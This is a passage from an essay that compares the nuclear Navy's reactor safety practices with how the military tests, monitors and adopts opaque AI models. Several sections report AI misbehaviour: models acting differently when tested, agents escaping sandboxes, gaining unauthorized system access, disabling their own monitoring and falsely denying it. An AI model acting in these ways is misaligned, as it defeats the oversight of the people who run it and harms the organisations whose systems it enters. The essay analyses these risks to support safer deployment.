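Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because its maker might have fallen behind. His remedy is to use several, which protects the military from losing access but makes technical ownership harder. A military that runs three companies' models has to learn three unrelated systems that each change every few months, rather than one family of reactors. Michael also said that people using the Maven command software liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model, and found Grok faster than both. Those comparisons do not show whether the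 new models make different mistakes from the old one.

The military could gain more control by holding a copy of a model's weights. It could then keep a version it had already tested, run it on its own classified computers and examine its internal workings. It could also keep the model running if the supplier stopped cooperating. Contract terms would still apply, so a copy of the weights would not have settled the dispute with Anthropic. To trace a fault to its source, engineers would also need to know how the company trained the model, which they couldn't learn from the weights. Companies would be reluctant to hand over the weights, their most valuable secret. One possible compromise is the nuclear program's arrangement, in which the government owns the laboratories and a contractor operates them.

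Using open-weight models, which anyone can download, would avoid this negotiation. But some of the most studied ones, such as Qwen, come from Chinese companies, and the military would have to consider whether somebody had trained a hidden fault into them.

Employing in-house experts looks more achievable. Naval Reactors' headquarters managed with about 380 people in 2003, so a few hundred might be enough for the most dangerous AI systems. The main obstacle would probably be pay, because AI companies want the same people. These experts could not fully explain why a model gave a particular answer, but they could know which tasks it tends to fail, which inputs make it unreliable and what changed in the latest version. They could also understand the ordinary software around the model, which determines what data it receives, what tools it can use and when a person must approve its actions. A named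 officer could be responsible for all of that software, much as Rickover was for a reactor.

But the officer would have to be slower than Rickover to remove safeguards, because nobody can be sure which ones are unnecessary with an opaque model. Rickover could disable some of the interlocks on the *Nautilus* prototype because he knew what each one protected against.

### Training people in causes without a theory

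A reactor operator can work out the cause of strange readings, even in an accident nobody has seen before, because water boils according to the same physical laws in every plant. People who use opaque AI have no comparable theory to reason from. If a model labels a fishing boat as a missile launcher, the user has no short list of physical causes to check. The user can ask the model for its reasons, but the answer is also generated text and may not describe what produced the label.

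Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, are trying to develop a theory, and they made real progress in late 2026. Much of this work concerns neurons, the small units in a network that each combine many inputs into a single number, called an activation. Most researchers had come to think individual neurons were too confusing to study, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an early image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones.

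In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread this evidence. He now thinks the famous neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. He also estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. He and his colleagues could not yet understand about 2 to 4 percent. In 2023 a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

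His colleagues then tested similar ideas on another open model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92 percent of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron did. Given only that description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

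Anthropic published a related paper on November 23, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap 2026), which examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects that activate it seem unrelated, but it makes the same contribution each time. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

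Others doubt that this makes large models much easier to understand. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports tests of 23 open models, which found that larger models use a smaller share of their neurons to process each token (a word or piece of a word) but need more neurons in total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these methods work on the companies' private models.

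Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, knowing what each one does is different from predicting what the whole model will do. A reactor engineer can calculate how quickly power will rise when a control rod moves an inch, but nobody can calculate from a model's neurons how often it will mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier in smoke. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. It found that they could detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained for the purpose. It also found that most of the "unlearning" methods it tested, which are supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, seemed to hide it instead. A model that has stopped showing a fault may therefore still have it, which weakens the argument that AI is safer to rush than a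 reactor because engineers can repair it quickly.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to fully understand models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring only the written reasoning may miss more.

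Some of the resulting tools are more like instruments on a control panel than a theory. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe internal activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions helped them diagnose safety problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions. People could therefore trust a misleading description, as the operators at Three Mile Island trusted the valve light.

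Even without a theory of how an AI system works, a military can train people on how it behaves. Instructors could plant errors in its output during exercises and see who catches them. Crews could practice doing the job with the system switched off, and requalify whenever a new model arrives, as sailors do when they join a new ship. This would help with automation bias, the tendency to surrender one's own judgment to a machine. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) identified that bias as a danger in a nuclear crisis. The training would help much less with faults that nobody has seen yet, which Rickover meant to prepare people for by teaching them causes.

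### Proof before use

Tests of the *Nautilus* prototype showed how the submarine's reactor would behave because the two shared a design, and because a reactor behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. But a frontier model may be changed between testing and deployment, and it may behave differently when it is being tested.

Suppose the Navy wants to show that an AI system for identifying targets fails on fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. To support that claim with 95 percent confidence, it needs about 30,000 representative tasks without a failure, by the same arithmetic that applies to accident-free reactor-years. If the system fails once, the Navy needs about 47,000 tasks. The table assumes that reviewers can check 200 results a day.

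| Failure rate to rule out | Tasks needed with no failures | Tasks needed with one failure | Time to check, with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 150 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | about 4 years |

A computer could run 30,000 tasks quickly, but somebody has to work out the right answers. At 10 minutes a task, that would take 5,000 hours, or about 28 people working full time for a month. At 200 results a day, the 30 days the January memorandum allows would be enough only to show a failure rate below about one in 2,000.

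The tasks also have to resemble real use. Suppose that one target in a hundred is deliberately disguised, and that the system gets 5 percent of the disguised ones wrong and never fails on the rest. Its real failure rate is one in 2,000, but it would pass 30,000 tests without an error if none of them included a disguised target. Peacetime data may well lack disguised targets, because the enemy has not yet started trying to fool the system.

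When a company replaces its model, the Navy needs new evidence. It can reuse the old test, which saves most of the work of finding the right answers, but only if the test has stayed secret. Otherwise the company might train on the answers, even by accident, and the results would be as uninformative as those of the Charleston sailors who had the answer key. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that a Pentagon testing manual already requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data.

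Sean Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, also reports that the services routinely take three to six months or more to authorize software for their networks. They have no common standard for how much evidence approval requires. If the Air Force approved a model that predicts engine failures and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy wouldn't even have to read the Air Force's results. A common standard would save time without weakening the tests, so both sides of the debate over speed should support one.

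Frontier models also often suspect they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior in use. Developers have not solved this problem. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. In October, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of that judgment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

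This is much less reassuring than a reactor test. If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to do great harm, a more capable successor may not be safe, and the Pentagon wants each successor within 30 days. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more generally that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that training may simply have taught models to do well on the existing tests.

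A safety case is a more promising substitute for proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI said that structured safety documents should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

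A safety case is useful because it does not have to depend on the model behaving well. For example, engineers can argue that a planning model has no connection to any weapon, and inspectors can check the wiring and software permissions. This isolation is the nearest equivalent to a reactor's wide safety margins. It becomes less useful as the military gives a model more to do, because a system that launches interceptors needs access to them.

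The Navy could also run a new system silently alongside the people who now do the job, and compare its answers with theirs before anyone relies on it. Because the tasks would be real, the model would be less likely to behave as if it were being tested. At 200 tasks a day, this method would also take 150 days to reach 30,000 tasks.

Finally, the military could imitate the reactors' duplicate equipment by having a second model check the first. If each model fails once in 1,000 tasks and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on the same task about once in a million. But if the second model also fails on one in ten of the tasks the first one fails, both will fail once in 10,000 tasks, a hundred times as often. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so some shared failures are likely, and the military would have to measure how often they occur.

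### Reporting, stopping and inspection

A sailor can report a strange result without being able to explain it, and an inspector can check whether anyone acted on the report. People can do both without understanding how the machine works, and AI companies used versions of these practices in 2026.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In this respect, OpenAI is more open than Naval Reactors, which publishes no comparable list of near misses. But OpenAI did not always report incidents promptly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects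 minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Naval Reactors took about 36 hours to act on its faulty circuit in 2003. A military that learned of a fault in its targeting software three months late might have used the software for an entire campaign.

A rule requiring prompt reporting helps only if someone notices the problem. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Each happened during a cybersecurity test in which the model had been wrongly told that it had no internet access. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. They then searched about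 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

This is a good argument for outside inspection, because preparing for METR exposed a mistake that Anthropic's own search had missed. It also shows that AI is in one way easier to investigate than a reactor crew, because a company can record everything a model writes and does, then search it all later for a kind of fault nobody had thought to look for at the time.

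Stopping a system is almost as simple in principle. In August, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason, early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1. This time a research model had reached the internet through a gap in web address filtering, and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

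These pauses are encouraging because they show that a company under intense commercial pressure can stop its most important work. The failed kill switch shows that the power to stop a system is of little use unless people regularly test how they would stop it, a lesson Rickover's successors would recognize. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

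Thirty-five seconds is fast for a data center but slow for combat, where a cruise missile flying at 500 miles an hour would cover almost five miles. The figure also leaves out the time people need to notice a problem and decide to act. The monitoring system also has to be beyond the model's reach. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. The Navy has never had to plan for that, because a reactor cannot switch off its own instruments to finish a task.

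Outside inspectors can now see much more than they could a year ago. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can remove confidential information from their risk analysis but cannot veto its publication.

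METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's inspectors found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Outsiders must therefore take much of METR's conclusion on trust, as they do with secret reviews of naval reactors. A military customer could insist that its own cleared inspectors see the full evidence.

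Access does not guarantee a clear answer either, since METR's staff thought much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. But METR could still usefully disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. For weapons, the military would also need inspectors aboard ships and in command posts, because METR can examine how a company builds a model but not how a tired crew uses it.

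### Things that armed forces already trust without explanation

The most natural objection is that armed forces have always relied on things they could not fully explain. A captain cannot inspect a young officer's brain or prove how the officer will act in a first battle, so the Navy uses examinations, supervised practice and a record of past behavior. Naval Reactors itself trusts its plants to thousands of people whose judgment nobody can derive from physics. If relying on them is reasonable, demanding a complete theory of an AI system before using it seems unfair.

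This objection is a good reason not to demand a complete explanation. In some ways AI is easier to check than a person, because testers can give identical copies of a model 30,000 tasks and search every transcript. But the Navy still needs evidence, and it has far more experience of how people fail than of how AI fails. An officer's mistakes usually affect one ship, whereas copies of a model could make the same mistake across the fleet on the same day. An officer also remains broadly the same person from one month to the next, and can be held to account. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that commanders should remain responsible for decisions influenced by AI. That is reasonable only if they have enough evidence to judge when to rely on the system and enough time to overrule it.

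Armed forces have also used rule-based automation in nuclear operations for decades, as Horowitz and colleagues note. People wrote those rules and can read them, although the systems often perform poorly in situations that the rules did not anticipate. In 2019, the same researchers judged that machine learning systems were not mature enough to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control. The technology has improved a great deal since then, so that judgment needs fresh evidence, but these systems still get their behavior from training rather than from rules that people can read.

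A second objection is that most military uses of AI are nothing like a reactor. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a memo can read the result and correct it. If 1.5 million people each gave GenAI.mil one task a day and it failed at one in 10,000, there would be about 150 failures a day, and hardly any would matter. The burden of reactor standards would far outweigh their benefit here. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could do what took four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not let users build agents or connect it to their inboxes.

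The same two features would also make mistakes more dangerous, because an agent that can send email can act on a mistake before anyone reads it. Offices could therefore set the level of review by what a system can do and who relies on its output, and repeat the review whenever either changes. Under this rule, the official could have an agent for routine correspondence within days, but the office would need months of evidence before using the same model to help choose targets.

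## How the nuclear Navy itself is using AI

Naval Reactors now has to decide how much to rely on AI, and its choices are the most direct evidence of whether its caution can coexist with the Pentagon's hurry to adopt AI. People in the nuclear Navy are already trying AI for plant design and maintenance, but there is no public sign that AI controls any American naval reactor.

### Designing plants and detecting faults

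The Software Engineering Institute, a research center at Carnegie Mellon University, is helping the Naval Nuclear Laboratory use machine learning to design propulsion plants. The university says the goal is to cut the time needed to design and build a plant from several decades to several years, and to shorten major refueling overhauls by years. The institute's staff call this applied research and don't name any ship or plant that uses the results.

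The program has good reason to want faster design. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, officials warn that 22 years separate the design of the Columbia-class plant from that of the next attack submarine, the longest gap in the program's history. Engineers who rarely design a whole plant may lose the skill. The program plans to put some of the new technology into later Virginia-class submarines first, which will give its designers practice and reduce the risk. Officials do not mention AI in describing this work, for which they requested $96.6 million in fiscal 2027 and expect to need $317.6 million a year by 2031.

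The Navy's shipbuilding command is more open about its interest in AI. Shephard's *US Navy weighs “Super Intelligence” role in designing a quieter SSN(X)* reported in November 2026 that the command was asking companies how AI could help design the new submarine. The Navy does not expect to buy the first one until about 2040, so the command is still gathering ideas. Its interest may not extend to the reactor.

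Opaque AI is fairly safe to use in design because people can inspect what it produces. If a model suggests a new route for a pipe, an engineer can calculate the stresses in the usual way without knowing how the model found the route. The program can then build and test the pipe.

But checking takes time too. Suppose a plant takes 20 years, half for design and half for checking, testing and construction. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the plant still takes 11 years. The institute's staff recognize this and want to speed up analysis and verification as well. Some of that could be harmless, such as software that runs the standard calculations overnight. Letting one model approve another's design would be much riskier, because both might miss the same flaws.

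The institute is also working with the laboratory on models that detect anomalies in a plant before they cause a shutdown or a safety failure. Such models typically learn how a plant's readings vary together in normal operation, then flag combinations that don't fit. For example, a pump's vibration might be within limits but higher than usual for its speed and temperature.

False alarms could make such a detector useless. If it checks the plant once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm once in 10,000 checks, it will give about 53 false alarms a year. Even if the plant has ten real faults that year and the detector catches them all, about five in six alarms will be false. The crew might then learn to ignore the detector. If false alarms are rare, the crew may instead treat the absence of an alarm as proof that all is well. The institute plans new operator displays to "promote trust" in machine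 learning, but the crew also needs to know when not to rely on it.

### The submarine force's AI competition

AI comes closer to working reactors when sailors use it for maintenance. On August 26, 2026, the Navy's Atlantic submarine force gave awards to five sailors in its first Project Silent Edge competition, held to find ways to reduce paperwork and improve readiness with generative AI. Submarine Force Atlantic (2026) reports that Senior Chief Jonathan Ashton won the category for senior enlisted sailors on ships. Ashton is a nuclear-trained machinist's mate on *Oklahoma*, a Virginia-class submarine that the Navy had not yet commissioned. His workflow compares the reactor plant's preventive maintenance schedule with current plant conditions to prevent conflicts.

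A conflict could arise if the schedule called for work on a backup pump on the same day as a test that needed the pump. A false alarm from the workflow wastes a few minutes. If the workflow misses a real conflict, the officers who authorize the work should still notice it, but after a year of correct answers they might look less carefully.

The risk also depends on how Ashton used AI. He may have a model compare the schedule with the plant data every time, or he may have had it write an ordinary program to do the comparison. Engineers can read and test such a program, and it will give the same answer for the same inputs. The Navy's announcement does not specify which method he used, where the plant data comes from or whether any crew relies on the workflow.

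Another sailor on *Oklahoma*, Richard Abbuhl, tied for the junior enlisted award with a tool that sorts checklists for technical changes and sends them to the right reviewers. Lieutenant Matthew Dwyer, at a submarine training center in Georgia, built a tool that audits instructors' qualifications in minutes instead of hours. That is useful, but an audit of records can only find missing or inconsistent entries, so it would probably have passed the Charleston instructors who cheated, because their records showed they were qualified.

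The fleet ran this competition, and the announcement does not mention Naval Reactors. The Atlantic and Pacific submarine forces plan to issue joint guidance on adopting AI. Rickover would probably have wanted the guidance before the competition, but letting sailors experiment with schedules is a low-risk way to learn what the guidance should cover.

### A small model that cites the manuals

*Optimizing Reactor Plant Maintenance*, by Lieutenants Greenbaum and Freschi, who led reactor divisions on aircraft carriers, proposes putting a small language model on a ruggedized computer aboard each nuclear ship. The model would have 1 billion to 10 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, and would run without an internet connection. Ships at sea often limit their transmissions to avoid detection, so their crews can't count on GenAI.mil.

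The model would use a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Software first splits the manuals, maintenance logs and equipment histories into short passages. It turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a sailor asks a question, the software turns it into a list in the same way and finds the passages with the most similar lists. The model then writes an answer based on those passages and shows where each part came from.

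Greenbaum and Freschi give the example of a noisy coolant pump. A technician today may spend hours comparing old records, sending vibration data to contractors ashore and searching several manuals, then hours more preparing the repair paperwork. With the model, the technician would describe the noise and within seconds get a likely cause, reports of similar failures on sister ships and a draft repair procedure. Naval Reactors would control the central database and send out monthly updates. The training sites in South Carolina and New York would test the system before any ship received it.

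This plan is thoughtful, and much of it follows the program's own habits. But Greenbaum and Freschi claim that it would work "without the danger of hallucinations" (false answers that a model makes up), while the title of the paper they cite for this says only that retrieval "reduces" hallucination.

Retrieval can still fail. The software may find the manual for a slightly different pump, or an outdated version of the right one. It may return a repair step without the warning printed above it, because the two fell into different passages. The model may also misstate a passage that the software retrieved correctly. Citations help a technician catch a wrong step, but an omitted step has no citation to check, so the technician would have to read the whole procedure in the manual to notice it. That would use up some of the time saved.

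Small error rates also add up in a long procedure. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each step wrong, and the errors are independent, a 40-step procedure has about a 4 percent chance of containing at least one error. A safer version would find the approved procedure and display it unchanged. That would keep much of the benefit, since Greenbaum and Freschi mainly complain about how long it takes to find things.

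Idaho National Laboratory (2026) gives some reason for caution. It tested language models on the regulatory documents of civilian reactors and reported in March that they still performed less well than its researchers wanted. Models have improved since then, and a repair manual may be easier to interpret than a license. IT Revolution reports that the surface fleet is already piloting a similar offline assistant for radar maintenance. If the Navy measures how often that assistant is wrong, Naval Reactors could learn from its mistakes before trying one on a reactor plant.

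Greenbaum and Freschi also call the model "a learning accelerant", because sailors who spend less time searching would have more time to think about the plant. They offer no evidence for this. Some searching surely teaches nothing, such as hunting for the number of a discontinued part. But a sailor who reads three chapters to find one valve also learns what the valve is connected to, which is part of knowing why as well as what. Sailors might also spend the saved time on other chores.

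The training sites could test this claim with an experiment. Instructors could let half of a class use the model for several weeks while the other half used only the manuals. Both groups would then have to explain the cause of an unfamiliar fault without the model, since testing students with it would show only that the model was useful. If the students who had used the model did at least as well as the others, the claim would look much stronger.

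John Babick raised a similar worry about the surface fleet in a July 2026 article listed on CIMSEC's *Future Tech* page. He wrote that a destroyer's second-in-command should ask whether sailors will trust AI enough to use it "but not so much that they stop thinking for themselves". Greenbaum and Freschi propose that crews keep practicing the old way, as surface officers still learn to navigate on paper charts. This would protect the skill only if crews kept practicing after the model had become routine.

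### Reactor control and propulsion data

The program's leaders have said little in public about AI. In his written statement to the Senate in April 2026, Houston said that the program's workforce "ensures a human-in-the-loop" while using advanced technology. The passage was about staffing, and the statement never mentions AI, though in debates about AI the phrase usually means that a person must approve what a machine does. Houston had used almost the same words in May 2025 when describing specialists at the program's laboratories. Neither statement sets a rule about who or what may control a reactor.

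Naval Reactors does not appear to have published any such rule, and there seems to be no public rule on whether people may put naval propulsion information into AI tools. The program may well have internal rules on both. Headquarters must already approve changes to a plant, which should stop a crew from connecting a model to the controls.

The closest public rule on the nuclear Navy's use of AI is the U.S. Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It makes users responsible for checking AI output and requires the department's chief AI officer to approve "high-impact" uses. But, citing Reagan's 1982 order, it leaves the director of Naval Reactors to apply these requirements to his program "as deemed appropriate". The policy also excludes research and any AI that is part of a national security system, so it probably would not cover AI used in a warship's reactor.

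Houston's authority over reactor safety is set in statute, which gives him unusual freedom to go slowly. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board might challenge one of his rules but probably could not take away his power to make them. This legal protection may be the main reason the two cultures can coexist.

The rules on propulsion data are strict but mostly older than generative AI. The National Archives' *CUI Category* lists naval nuclear propulsion information as a category of controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Newport News Shipbuilding's *Safeguarding Unclassified Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information (U-NNPI)* (2025) tells suppliers to share this information only with US citizens or nationals who need it for their work, and to lock it up when nobody is using it. The memo does not mention AI. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping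 (STRM) Safeguarding of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information (NNPI)* (2026) dates the Navy instruction behind the memo to 2010.

The Navy allows propulsion data in its own cloud, but only for users who have completed a special setup, and it blocks them from opening the files over the ordinary internet, according to PEO Digital, the Navy office that runs the service. GenAI.mil is cleared for controlled unclassified information in general, ExecutiveGov reports, but that doesn't settle whether sailors may use it for propulsion data, which needs extra protection. A 2023 Navy memo quoted by Stars and Stripes (2025) warned that AI models save everything users type into them.

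The question matters for Ashton's workflow because Newport News Shipbuilding's definition of propulsion information includes the maintenance of propulsion plants, which would almost certainly cover a reactor maintenance schedule. Someone may have approved his use of the schedule, but outsiders cannot tell what the approval required without a public rule.

A need-to-know rule is also harder to apply to AI than to paper files. Engineers can limit a retrieval system to the documents each user may see, but a model trained on all the documents may reveal part of one to a user who isn't allowed to see it. This is a good reason to prefer retrieval, even though retrieval does not eliminate false answers.

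### Is the program's caution holding?

Naval Reactors still seems cautious about using AI at the reactor controls. The publicly described tools give advice, draft documents or sort paperwork. Even Greenbaum and Freschi want Naval Reactors to certify their system and keep it advisory. This is consistent with Rickover's principles, since he was willing to adopt new technology once it had been proven somewhere safer than a submarine.

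Civilian companies limit AI in about the same way as the Navy. California's Diablo Canyon, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes as the first American nuclear power plant to use generative AI, uses it to help with paperwork. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October IEEE Spectrum article reporting that companies have offered AI for nearly all 94 civilian reactors and that the operators of most of them have accepted. The two main assistants "report to humans" and are kept out of plant operations. Keeping AI away from the controls may therefore reflect caution across the nuclear industry, not just in the Navy.

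The opposing view is that caution is eroding, starting with peripheral uses of AI. Advice can become a decision when the person receiving it has no time to check it or no longer knows how. Without operating any controls, a maintenance tool could influence which pump a crew takes apart, and a fault detector could influence whether they shut down the reactor. The fleet's competition also shows that AI can enter reactor work through scheduling and administration, where people may not think of it as a safety matter.

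One line in the 2027 budget request is weaker support for this view than it might seem. Officials want to validate old design assumptions in order to "reduce required conservatism" and keep ships in service longer. This mostly means replacing cautious guesses about how heavily a ship would use its reactor with records of actual use. That is a sound use of evidence, and the officials do not connect it with AI. It would be worrying if engineers began to accept a model's predictions in place of measurements.

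So far the erosion has been predicted more than observed. The public evidence of AI in the program's work is mainly a research project, a competition and an essay, and secrecy could be hiding either more adoption or more caution. The best early sign would be a change in staffing or in the time allowed for checks. If a ship receives an AI assistant and keeps the same technicians, training and reviews, a wrong answer will usually waste a few hours. But the ship will depend on the assistant if the Navy cuts those things because of it, even if it is still described as advisory in every manual. The temptation to make those cuts will be strong, because most of the savings that the institute and the two lieutenants hope for would come from reducing that human work.
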